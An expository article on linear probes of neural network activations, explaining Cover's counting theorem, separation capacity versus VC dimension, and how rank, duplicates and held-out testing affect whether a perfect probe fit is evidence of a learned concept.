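# Cheap linear separability: why a hyperplane can split almost any labels in high-dimensional activations, and which controls a probe needs

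## Linear probes and the inference from separation to representation

Two sets of points are linearly separable when a flat boundary can put all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Researchers use this property to look for concepts inside neural networks. For example, they record the numbers a network computes while it processes true and false sentences, treat each record as a point, and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. When the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the network represents the difference between truth and falsehood.

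Activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, while many studies have only hundreds of examples. With so many more dimensions than examples, a hyperplane can usually split the examples perfectly whatever their labels are, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. Separation alone is therefore not evidence that the network has learned something.

### Activations and their width

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input or token (a word or word fragment). Most current language models are transformers, which stack several dozen layers. Each layer produces one activation per token. The number of coordinates in this vector, *d*, is the model's width or hidden dimension. Researchers who want one point per sentence often use the activation at the last token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that activation can depend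 on the whole sentence. Others average activations over tokens or treat each token as a separate example.

Widths of several thousand are normal. DeepSeek (2026) reports a hidden dimension of 4,096 for V4 Flash and 7,168 for the larger V4 Pro. Both models also carry a state between layers that is four times as wide as the input to any single layer, so a probe on that state would have 16,384 or 28,672 coordinates. Small models are not much narrower. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists widths of 4,096 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1,024 for the 0.8-billion-parameter model in the same family. A study with 400 labelled sentences and a model of width 4,096 has about ten coordinates per example.

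### Hyperplanes and the bias coordinate

A hyperplane in *d* dimensions is the set of points *x* that satisfy

*w* · *x* + *b* = 0,

where *w* · *x* stands for *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to the hyperplane and fixes its orientation; the bias *b* shifts it away from the origin. A probe assigns a point to one class if *w* · *x* + *b* is positive and to the other if it is negative. With the two classes coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a set of *N* labelled examples is linearly separable exactly when some *w* and *b* make *y*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*) greater than zero for every example *i*.

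A probe's bias *b* can be treated as one more weight. If we append a coordinate fixed at 1 to every activation *x*, and append *b* to the weight vector *w*, the dot product of the two longer vectors is still *w* · *x* + *b*. For example, if two points on a line, at 2 and 5, have opposite labels, a probe without a bias cannot separate them, because its only possible boundary is the origin and both points lie to the right of it. With the extra coordinate, the points become (2, 1) and (5, 1), and the weight vector (1, −3.5) gives −1.5 for the first and +1.5 for the second. A hyperplane with a bias in *d* dimensions is therefore equivalent to a hyperplane through the origin in *d* + 1 dimensions. Results about hyperplanes through the origin, including Thomas Cover's count of the labellings a hyperplane can produce, apply to a probe with a bias once *d* + 1 replaces *d*.

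### Fitting a probe

When a separating hyperplane exists, there are infinitely many, because tilting or shifting one slightly usually gives another. Common methods find different ones.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*)), and is fitted by finding the *w* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which takes the activation at the last token of each sentence, minimises the average negative log-probability of the labels plus a penalty α‖*w*‖², and tunes α on a separate development set. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. When the classes are separable, no best solution exists without the penalty, because scaling up a *w* and *b* that separate them always improves the fit.

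A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the hyperplane with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. It minimises ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ ξᵢ subject to *y*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, where each ξᵢ ≥ 0 measures how far example *i* falls short of the required margin and *C* sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. With a very large *C*, the method becomes a test of separability. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) sets *C* to 10¹⁰ and counts two classes as separable if the fitted SVM makes no errors.

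Computing the mean-difference direction requires no optimisation, only averaging the activations of each class and subtracting one average from the other. The result is used as *w*, with a threshold somewhere between the two averages. Saglam and colleagues describe this vector as the normal of the maximum-margin hyperplane, but that is not true in general, because all the examples determine the averages, whereas only those nearest the boundary determine the maximum margin. The mean difference can even miss a separation that exists. For example, if one class has points at (−1, 1) and (10, 1) and the other has points at (1, −1) and (−10, −1), the horizontal axis separates them. The difference of the averages is (9, 2), and along that direction (−1, 1) scores −7 while (1, −1) scores +7, so no threshold separates the classes. The failure of a mean-difference probe is therefore weak evidence against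 separability. When such a probe succeeds, it does so with much less flexibility to fit the labels than an SVM has.

### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

Training accuracy is the share of the *N* fitted examples that end up on the correct side of the hyperplane. A training accuracy of 100% shows only that some hyperplane separates those examples under those labels. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that played no part in fitting the probe or in choosing it. It is easy to let test examples influence the choice of probe. A researcher who fits a probe at each of 64 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose a layer, so the score will tend to be somewhat too high. Small test sets also make the score noisy. On 100 balanced examples, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of five percentage points around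 50%.

A probe's score also depends on how the examples are split between training and testing. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on activations of the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect which parts of a generated reference the model had invented. They assigned 80% of research topics to training and 20% to testing, so no probe was tested on a topic it had been trained on. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen invented item above a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for authors, titles, years, venues and DOIs each reached an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on new topics, but when a probe was applied to a different field from the one it was trained on, its AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59. The results on new topics are therefore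 evidence of a regularity, but only within the kind of data the probes were trained on.

### From thermometers to claims about concepts

The term "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked with image classifiers and froze the network so that fitting the probe could not alter it. In ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, the probe's error on validation images fell almost steadily from 99% at the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

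They noted that a layer computes its output from the layer below and cannot add information about the image, so the falling error reflects how easily a linear classifier can use the information, not how much of it there is. They preferred validation loss to training loss. They also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would leave its measurements "entirely meaningless". On one network, where some layers had more than 400,000 features, they kept only 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer. They also reported that layers of a network with random weights were already useful to a probe. Most of the cautions in the later literature appear here in some form.

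Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the categories the network was trained to output, so the probe wasn't needed to show that the network had learned them. Later work probed for properties that aren't part of any training objective, and the probe is often the only evidence that the network represents them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) calls linear probing a standard tool and lists parts of speech, coreference and world knowledge among its past targets. It also uses the angles between the probes' weight vectors to show how concepts relate. The background assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space.

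A probe tests one labelling, though, and any conclusion about a concept is the researcher's inference. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones scored only 62 to 75%. Probes on the same model reached 99% when the labels were instead "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player about to move.

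The study by Saglam and colleagues is a direct modern example of inferring representation from separability. They ran scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 language models, from GPT-2 (width 768) to Mistral Small 3 (width 5,120), and took the activation at each abstract's last token. They then used the SVM described above to test all 15 pairs of fields at every layer. All 15 pairs were perfectly separable in the best layers of Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1-8B. None was in the smallest GPT-2, though average accuracy still reached 96.7%. They call the results "compelling evidence" that language models develop an interpretable internal geometry, and they attribute the gains in larger models to wider spaces that better capture complex semantic structure.

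The paper excludes two further fields because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, which is less than the width of some of the models, and any such sets would be "trivially linearly separable". The remaining pairs have roughly 31,000 to 40,000 abstracts, or six to eight examples per coordinate even in the widest model. By Cover's count, random labels on points in general position stop being separable at around two examples per coordinate, so dimension alone does not explain this result. But the paper tests separability only on the fitted examples, and it reports no comparison with shuffled labels or an untrained network.

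### The inference in four steps

The reasoning that leads from a probe to a claim about the network has four steps.

1. A hyperplane separates the activations of the two classes.
2. It would be unlikely to do so unless the concept organised the activations.
3. Training produced that organisation.
4. So the network has learned to represent the concept.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state a short version of this inference, that if a variable can be linearly decoded from a network's features, it counts as an axis of what the network has learned. They consider this test too permissive. Their evidence comes from vision models and probes that predict continuous quantities, so the numbers do not transfer directly to two-class probes on text, but the argument has the same structure.

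For step 1, an SVM or a linear program can determine whether any given set of examples is linearly separable. This step is disputed only when separation is inferred from weaker evidence, such as a two-dimensional plot.

Step 2 carries the statistical weight. An observation supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

P(separation | the concept organises the activations) / P(separation | it does not).

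Perfect separation is little evidence that activations represent a property if a hyperplane would almost certainly separate the labels anyway, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. Cover's theorem gives the probability of separating random labels when the points are in general position. In real data, low rank, duplicate activations and margin requirements change that probability. Experiments with random labels show that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new examples, and projections can produce clean clusters from noise. The shuffled-label control estimates the probability of separation by chance for a particular dataset and probing procedure. A control task, which gives each word type a fixed random label, measures how much of a probe's held-out success could come from memorising words.

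A study can establish step 2 and still fail at step 3, because the inputs have structure before any network processes them. For example, abstracts in physics and biology use different words, and a network with random weights preserves much of that difference. Measuring how much of the separation training has added requires a comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture.

The conclusion in step 4 can fail even when steps 1 to 3 hold, because the labels may coincide with another property of the examples. If every false sentence in a dataset contains a negation, a trained network can separate true from false by detecting the negation, even on new examples. Saglam and colleagues addressed one such confound by masking rare words, and for most pairs of fields accuracy stayed high until they had masked 50 to 60% of the vocabulary scale they used.

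Step 4 also depends on what "represent" means. Kutluozen and colleagues trained small networks to report two hidden variables, with and without a penalty on large weights. A linear readout recovered the variables perfectly from both kinds of network. The variables linearly accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations with the penalty and 78% without it. If "represent" means only that a linear readout exists, both kinds of network represent the variables equally well. If it means that the activations are arranged mainly by the variables, the networks differ, and probe accuracy would not reveal the difference. In a still stronger sense, a network represents a variable only if it uses the direction the readout finds to produce its output. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

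## How many labellings a hyperplane can produce: Cover's theorem

### When the activations are linearly independent

The simplest case needs only linear algebra. Stack the *N* activations as the rows of a matrix *X* with *N* rows and *d* columns. The product *Xw* then lists the scores that a probe with weight vector *w* and no bias gives to the examples. Write the labels as a vector *y* of plus and minus ones. Any *w* that solves

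*Xw* = *y*

gives each example a score equal to its own label, so every example lands on the correct side of the hyperplane.

Activations are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible only if *N* is at most *d*. The matrix *X* then has rank *N*, so *Xw* = *y* has a solution for every *y*, such as *w* = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*. This holds whether the labels in *y* come from the truth values of sentences or from coin flips, so all 2ᴺ labellings are separable.

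The two points on a line from the previous section, at 2 and 5, are a small example of this. Appending the bias coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (5, 1), which are linearly independent. For the labels −1 and +1, the equations 2*w* + *b* = −1 and 5*w* + *b* = +1 give *w* = 2/3 and *b* = −7/3. For the labels +1 and +1, they give *w* = 0 and *b* = 1. Reversing the signs of *w* and *b* in each solution produces the other two labellings.

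A probe with a bias can fit any labels on up to *d* + 1 examples in this way. A study with 400 sentences and activations of width 4,096 is far below that limit. If its 400 activations are linearly independent, a probe can fit all 2⁴⁰⁰ possible labellings. The researcher's labelling is one of these, so a perfect fit to it was guaranteed in advance.

### The count for any number of points

Once *N* exceeds *d*, the activations cannot all be linearly independent, and *Xw* = *y* has no solution for most labellings. But a hyperplane separates the labels as long as every score has the right sign, whatever its size. Many labellings therefore stay separable well beyond *N* = *d*, and Cover's theorem gives their exact number.

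The theorem assumes that the points are in general position. For hyperplanes through the origin, this means that every subset of *d* or fewer points is linearly independent. For hyperplanes with a bias, every subset of *d* + 1 or fewer points must be affinely independent, so no three points lie on one line in the plane, and no four lie on one plane in three dimensions. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes general position as a rather weak condition, since points drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian meet it with probability 1. Real activations can fail to meet it, and a hyperplane can then produce fewer labellings but never more, because Cover's number is an upper limit for any arrangement of points, as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves.

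For *N* points in general position in *d* dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce is

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 Σ binom(*N* − 1, *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *d* − 1.

Here binom(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and it equals zero when *k* is larger than *n*. The factor 2 is there because a labelling and its reversal, with every plus and minus swapped, count as different. For a probe with a bias, *d* + 1 replaces *d*, so the sum runs up to *k* = *d*.

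For points in general position, the number of separable labellings depends only on *N* and *d*. It is the same whether the points form a diffuse cloud or two tight clusters. The theorem therefore yields a probability when only the labels are random. If each of the *N* points is labelled by a coin flip, the chance that the result is separable is *C*(*N*, *d*) / 2ᴺ.

### Where the theorem comes from

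The count is named after Thomas Cover because of *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965), where he presented it as a theorem of classical combinatorial geometry and extended earlier results by Robert Winder and others. He had given the proof and its history a year earlier in a report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964). A linear threshold unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of *w* · *x*, as a linear probe does.

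In the report, Cover traces the proof to the nineteenth-century Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who had asked how many regions *N* hyperplanes through the origin cut out of *d*-dimensional space. The number of regions equals the number of separable labellings because each activation *x* defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors, made up of all *w* with *w* · *x* = 0. Weight vectors on one side label *x* plus, and those on the other side label it minus. *N* activations define *N* such hyperplanes, which cut the space of weight vectors into regions. All weight vectors in one region produce the same labelling, and different regions produce different ones. In two dimensions, *N* different lines through the origin make 2*N* sectors, and the formula gives *C*(*N*, 2) = 2(1 + *N* − 1) = 2*N*.

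Steiner had already proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, according to Cover and Bradley Efron's *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (submitted in 1966). Cover's report also credits J. G. Wendel, who had found the same number when calculating the chance that some hemisphere contains all of *N* random points on the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions. That chance is *C*(*N*, *d*) / 2ᴺ. The two problems are connected because moving a point to the opposite side of the sphere has the same effect on separability as reversing its label. Cover credits Winder; Cameron; Joseph; and Perkins, Whitmore and Willis with the application to linearly separable labellings. All of them used a variant of Schläfli's argument.

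### What one more point does

The proof adds points one at a time and counts the separable labellings at each step. Suppose *N* points have *C*(*N*, *d*) separable labellings, and we add another point in general position. Take one separable labelling of the old points and consider all the hyperplanes through the origin that produce it.

Suppose one of these hyperplanes passes through the new point. Every old point lies some distance from the hyperplane, so we can tilt it slightly without changing any old point's label. The direction of the tilt determines whether the new point falls on the positive or negative side, so the old labelling extends to two labellings that include the new point.

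If no such hyperplane exists, the new point is on the same side of every hyperplane that produces the old labelling, so the old labelling extends to only one labelling of the enlarged set. To see why, suppose that two weight vectors, *u* and *v*, both produce the old labelling, but *u* gives the new point a positive score and *v* gives it a negative one. Each mixture (1 − *t*)*u* + *tv*, with *t* between 0 and 1, gives every old point a score between two scores of the correct sign, so it also produces the old labelling. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the new point's score changes continuously from positive to negative, so it is zero at some mixture. That mixture's hyperplane passes through the new point, which contradicts the assumption.

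An old labelling grows into two exactly when some *w* perpendicular to the new point can produce it. The vectors perpendicular to the new point form a space of *d* − 1 dimensions, and for any *w* in that space, an old point's score depends only on its projection onto the space. We can therefore count the separable labellings of the projected points instead. These points are still in general position, so there are *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) such labellings.

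The total after adding the point is twice this number plus one for each of the remaining labellings:

*C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = 2*C*(*N*, *d* − 1) + [*C*(*N*, *d*) − *C*(*N*, *d* − 1)] = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1).

The recursion needs two starting values. In one or more dimensions, a single nonzero point can have either label, so *C*(1, *d*) = 2. In zero dimensions, every score is zero and no labelling is possible, so *C*(*N*, 0) = 0. Every other entry in the table below is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry to the left of that one.

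| Points *N* | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 4 | All labellings, 2ᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |

The closed formula follows by applying the recursion repeatedly, as Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, does. One further application gives

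*C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N* − 1, *d*) + 2*C*(*N* − 1, *d* − 1) + *C*(*N* − 1, *d* − 2),

and the next has the coefficients 1, 3, 3, 1. These are the rows of Pascal's triangle. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains them by counting paths. To get from *N* points back to a single point takes *N* − 1 steps, and at each step a path either keeps its dimension or drops by one. There are binom(*N* − 1, *k*) paths that drop exactly *k* times. A path contributes 2 if it ends in at least one dimension, which requires *k* to be at most *d* − 1, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Adding up the contributions gives Cover's sum.

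When *N* is no larger than *d*, the sum includes every binomial coefficient in row *N* − 1 of Pascal's triangle. These add up to 2ᴺ⁻¹, and *C*(*N*, *d*) is twice the sum, or 2ᴺ. A hyperplane can therefore produce every labelling, as in the linearly independent case.

### Four points in the plane

A probe on two coordinates has three weights, including the bias. If no three of four points lie on one line, the probe can produce *C*(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of their 16 possible labellings.

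The corners of a square show which two labellings are missing. All eight labellings of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are separable. When we add (1, 1), the argument above implies that *C*(3, 2) = 6 of those eight should have a separating line through the new corner. If the three old corners share a label, the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2 passes through (1, 1) and has all of them on one side. If only (1, 0) differs from the other two, a line through (1, 1) can separate it from them, and the same is true of (0, 1). Each of these three patterns occurs with either sign, which makes six labellings, and in each of them (1, 1) can take either label.

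The remaining pattern has (0, 0) on one side and (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the other. Here the new corner has no choice. Write *f*(*x*) for the score *w* · *x* + *b*. On the corners of the square, every such function satisfies

*f*(0, 0) + *f*(1, 1) = *f*(1, 0) + *f*(0, 1).

No line can give (0, 0) and (1, 1) one label and the other two corners the opposite label, because one side of the equation would then be positive and the other negative. This labelling and its reversal are the two missing ones. They are known as XOR, for "exclusive or", because the label depends on whether exactly one of the two coordinates is 1.

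If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, there are still two impossible labellings. They are the ones that give the inner point one label and the three outer points the other. A line cannot produce them because any half-plane that contains a triangle's corners also contains its inside.

A third coordinate can make XOR separable. If we append the product *x*₁*x*₂ to each corner, the score 2*x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + ½ is positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative at the other two. A number drawn at random for each corner would work as well, even though it carries no information about the labels, because all 16 labellings of four points are separable if the points do not lie in a common plane.

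Cover's paper extends the theorem to curved boundaries. A quadratic boundary is a hyperplane in a space whose coordinates include all the squares and pairwise products of the original ones. The number of labellings it can produce therefore depends on the number of adjustable weights rather than the number of activation coordinates. A quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has 8,394,753 weights, so it could fit any labels on that many examples if the points are in general position for quadratic boundaries.

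### A probe on 4,096 coordinates

DeepSeek's V4 Flash has activations of width 4,096, so a linear probe on them has 4,097 weights, including the bias. If the activations are in general position, the probe can separate every labelling of up to 4,097 examples. At 4,098 examples the formula gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁸ − 2 separable labellings, so exactly two fail, as with four points in the plane. At 5,000 examples, the fraction that fails is still below one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

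Coin tosses are a convenient way to follow the fraction further. Dividing Cover's sum by 2ᴺ gives the probability that *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most *d* − 1 heads, or at most 4,096 heads for this probe. The expected number of heads is (*N* − 1)/2, with a standard deviation of √(*N* − 1)/2. For large *N* the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution, so

fraction separable ≈ Φ((8,194 − *N*) / √(*N* − 1)),

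where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. Cover and Orhan both give versions of this approximation. At *N* = 8,194 the fraction is exactly one half, because 8,193 tosses are as likely to give 4,096 heads or fewer as to give 4,097 or more.

| Examples *N* | (8,194 − *N*) / √(*N* − 1) | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | 4.46 | 99.9996% |
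| 8,000 | 2.17 | 98.5% |
| 8,100 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 8,194 | 0 | 50% |
| 8,300 | −1.16 | 12% |
| 8,400 | −2.25 | 1.2% |
| 8,600 | −4.38 | 0.0006% |

These percentages are the missing term in the previous section's likelihood ratio, at least when the rival hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. With 400 or even 7,800 examples, a hyperplane would almost always separate unrelated labels, so the ratio is practically 1 and a perfect fit is no evidence against that hypothesis. With 8,194 examples the ratio is at most 2. With 8,600, only about a tenth more than 7,800, it can exceed 100,000, which makes a perfect fit very strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

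Saglam and colleagues separated pairs of scientific fields with at least six abstracts per coordinate. By Cover's formula, the chance that a hyperplane could separate the same abstracts under labels assigned by coin flips is below one in 10³⁰⁰⁰, even in the widest model. This holds even if the activations are not in general position, because the formula gives an upper limit for any set of points.

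### Why the threshold is so sharp

Cover also considered what happens when random points with random labels arrive one after another. Eventually one example makes the set inseparable, and adding more points cannot make it separable again. The number of examples before that one has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get *d* heads. Its mean and median are both 2*d*. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives a textbook derivation of the mean, which Cover notes confirms a conjecture by Koford.

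The variance of this waiting time is also 2*d*, so its standard deviation is √(2*d*). This grows more slowly than the mean, so the transition narrows relative to the mean as *d* increases. With 10 weights, the probe fails on average at 20 examples, with a standard deviation of 4.5, or 22% of the mean. With 4,097 weights, the mean is 8,194 and the standard deviation is about 91, or 1.1%.

The threshold at twice the number of weights becomes sharper as the number of weights grows, as we can see by comparing numbers of examples 10% below and 10% above it. With 10 weights, 69% of labellings are separable for 18 points and 33% for 22, so the threshold is hard to notice. With 100 weights, the figures are 93% for 180 points and 9% for 220. With 4,097 weights, almost every labelling is separable at the lower number and almost none at the higher. Similarly, the proportion of heads in a run of coin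 tosses tends to get closer to one half as the run gets longer.

### Separation capacity and VC dimension

Cover proposed 2*d* as the natural separating capacity of a surface with *d* adjustable weights, or two examples per weight. Later authors also define the capacity as the number of points at which half of all labellings are still separable. A probe on *d* coordinates with a bias has *d* + 1 weights, so its capacity is 2(*d* + 1). That is 14,338 points for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, or 57,346 for a probe on the wider state between layers, and few probing datasets are that large.

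Learning theory more often describes a classifier's flexibility by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest *N* for which the classifier can produce all 2ᴺ labellings of at least one set of *N* points. For hyperplanes with a bias in *d* dimensions, the VC dimension is *d* + 1, which is half the separation capacity. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, describe the VC dimension as an existential threshold and the separation capacity as a universal one. Above the separation capacity, most labellings are impossible for almost every set of points, whereas the VC dimension depends only on whether one favourable set exists.

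The VC dimension also requires every labelling to be possible, while the separation capacity requires only half. In the plane, the VC dimension is 3 because a line can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. The separation capacity is 6 because a line can produce 32 of the 64 labellings of six points. At width 4,096, the VC dimension is 4,097 because a hyperplane can produce all but two of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁸ labellings of 4,098 points.

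A probe is easy to misjudge when the number of examples lies between the VC dimension and the separation capacity. With 6,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, for instance, a hyperplane cannot fit every labelling, but it can fit nearly all of them, almost certainly including one chosen by coin flips. A researcher who notices only that the dataset exceeds the VC dimension might wrongly conclude that a perfect fit must be meaningful. The separation capacity is the better guide to whether a perfect training fit is surprising. The VC dimension is mainly useful for guarantees that must hold in the worst case.

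### New examples are outside the count

Cover's theorem counts the linearly separable labellings of the points that a probe is fitted to. Suppose a researcher fits one probe to 400 sentences with their true labels and another to the same sentences with coin-flip labels, and both fit perfectly. The first probe may also do well on new sentences, if the true labels follow a pattern that the activations preserve, but the coin-flip labels have no pattern to carry over. The theorem's count is the same in both cases because it depends only on *N* and *d*.

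A separating plane exists for 100 linearly independent objects in 100 dimensions even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit there gives no reason to expect either success or failure on new examples. Performance on new examples depends on how the labels relate to the activations and on which of the many separating hyperplanes the fitting method selects. *Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, goes further than the existence of a separating plane justifies when it concludes that classifiers in such spaces should not be expected to generalise. It also advises against using spaces with more dimensions than training examples. Cover treated new points as a separate problem, asking how often the hyperplanes that fit the old points disagree about the next one. He deliberately left out the tendency of real categories to cluster and the tendency of training methods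 to place the boundary midway between them.

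## What changes for real activations: rank, duplicates and margins

Cover's formula gives the exact number of separable labellings only for points in general position, and activations may not be in general position. A network computes them from repetitive text through fixed weight matrices, so some sets of activations occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, and some activations are identical. In either case, a hyperplane can produce fewer labellings than the formula gives for the full number of coordinates.

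### Bounds for any set of activations

Häberle and Bölcskei bound the number of labellings that hyperplanes through the origin can produce, without assuming general position. Their bounds depend on the rank *r*, which is the dimension of the linear subspace the points span, and the Kruskal rank *s*, which is the largest number for which every subset of *s* points is linearly independent. If *s* = *r*, the number of labellings is exactly *C*(*N*, *r*). If 0 < *s* < *r*, it lies strictly between *C*(*N*, *s*) and *C*(*N*, *r*). For a probe with a bias, both ranks refer to the activations with the extra coordinate 1 appended.

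For example, four points in the plane, three of them on one line, have rank 3 and Kruskal rank 2 once the bias coordinate is added. The number of linearly separable labellings must therefore lie between *C*(4, 2) = 8 and *C*(4, 3) = 14. If the two outer points on the line share a label, the middle point must have it too, but if they differ, the middle point can have either label. This gives six labellings of the three points. The fourth point can have either label in each case, so the total is 12.

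The upper bound holds because any part of *w* perpendicular to the subspace spanned by the activations adds zero to every score. A probe with 4,096 weights on activations of rank 100 is therefore only as flexible as a probe with 100 weights.

The lower bound is much less useful in practice, because a single pair of identical activations reduces the Kruskal rank to 1, which lowers the bound to *C*(*N*, 1) = 2. The proof handles such cases by first removing the duplicates, which doesn't change the number of separable labellings, and a researcher can do the same.

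### When width overstates capacity

Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, computes 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix maps them to 4,096 coordinates. The head's outputs then have rank at most 128, or 129 with the bias coordinate. A probe on them has a capacity of at most twice that, 258 examples, compared with 8,194 for full-rank activations of the same width. If the probe separates 400 sentences perfectly, this is strong evidence that the labels are related to the outputs, because the chance of separating coin-flip labels is below one in a trillion.

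Häberle and Bölcskei also extend the separation capacity to data drawn from low-dimensional sets. They divide such a set into components by the number of dimensions needed to span each one, and show that the capacity is twice the smallest of these numbers. If the data come partly from a plane through the origin and partly from a 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity is 4. This makes sense because the threshold has to cover almost every possible dataset, including one that lies entirely in the plane. A dataset that mixes the components can stay separable with more points, so the rank of a study's own activations is a more useful number for that study.

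Data on a low-dimensional manifold can still have a high capacity if the manifold is curved. The curve of points (1, *t*, *t*², …, *t*^(*d*−1)) is one-dimensional, since a single number *t* fixes the position of a point on it, but any *d* distinct points on it are linearly independent. A hyperplane can therefore produce as many labellings of points on this curve as of the same number of points scattered through the whole space. Even if activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, as is often claimed, separation by chance is harder only if the manifold also lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

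### Identical activations with different labels

Two identical activations get the same score from every probe, so no hyperplane can separate them, however many dimensions they have. Identical activations often occur at the embedding layer, where a model looks up a vector for each token before any information moves between tokens. In models that do not add position information at this stage, the vector depends only on the token. If 400 sentences all end in a full stop, their last-token activations at this layer are identical, and a hyperplane can produce only two of the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible labellings, all plus and all minus.

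After the first attention layer, each full stop can carry information from its own sentence, and the 400 activations will usually differ. Training accuracy can then jump from 50% to 100% in one layer. With 4,096 coordinates, the same jump would occur for coin-flip labels, so it doesn't show that this layer computes the concept.

A few duplicates can greatly reduce the chance of separating random labels. Two identical activations get matching coin-flip labels half the time, so with 20 separate pairs, the chance that no pair has conflicting labels is about one in a million. The true labels may have no conflicts, because copies of a sentence are usually all true or all false. If a hyperplane can separate the true labels but not the random ones, the reason can therefore be repetition in the dataset.

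The same effect probably explains an odd result in a study of vision-language models, which take images and text. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine models the same questions with the original image and with a black one, and trained probes on the last text token to tell the two conditions apart. They used 1,000 examples per condition and five-fold cross-validation, which fits each probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. In eight models, accuracy was at least 99.6% from the first layer onward. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it started at 19% and reached 100% by layer 4.

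The 19% is far below chance, which is 50% here, but Hong and Quan describe it as chance and attribute it to the model's design, in which image information reaches the text through separate cross-attention layers. Before the first cross-attention layer, a question should have the same last-token activation with either image. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the first copy's label will wrongly predict the same label for the second.

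*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses identical vectors as a control. It tests whether a language model represents paths it did not choose in a small world described in text. The study pairs worlds in which the model makes the same choice but a different unchosen path continues. In the key condition, the vectors for the candidate paths are identical bit for bit in both worlds. A probe that receives only these vectors and the choice must give the same answer for both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. Any reliable excess over 50% would require other information. The measured accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above 50%.

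Nearly identical examples with different labels also occur in ordinary datasets. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation (2021)* measured how many examples had to be removed from each dataset in a collection of real ones to eliminate such pairs. Five of the datasets contained some. A hyperplane may still separate two points that differ slightly, but its margin cannot exceed half the distance between them.

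### Rank and spread

Rank counts every direction in which activations vary, however slightly. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds as much to the rank as one with a standard deviation of 100. It also adds as much to the number of separable labellings, because a probe can compensate for a small coordinate with a large weight.

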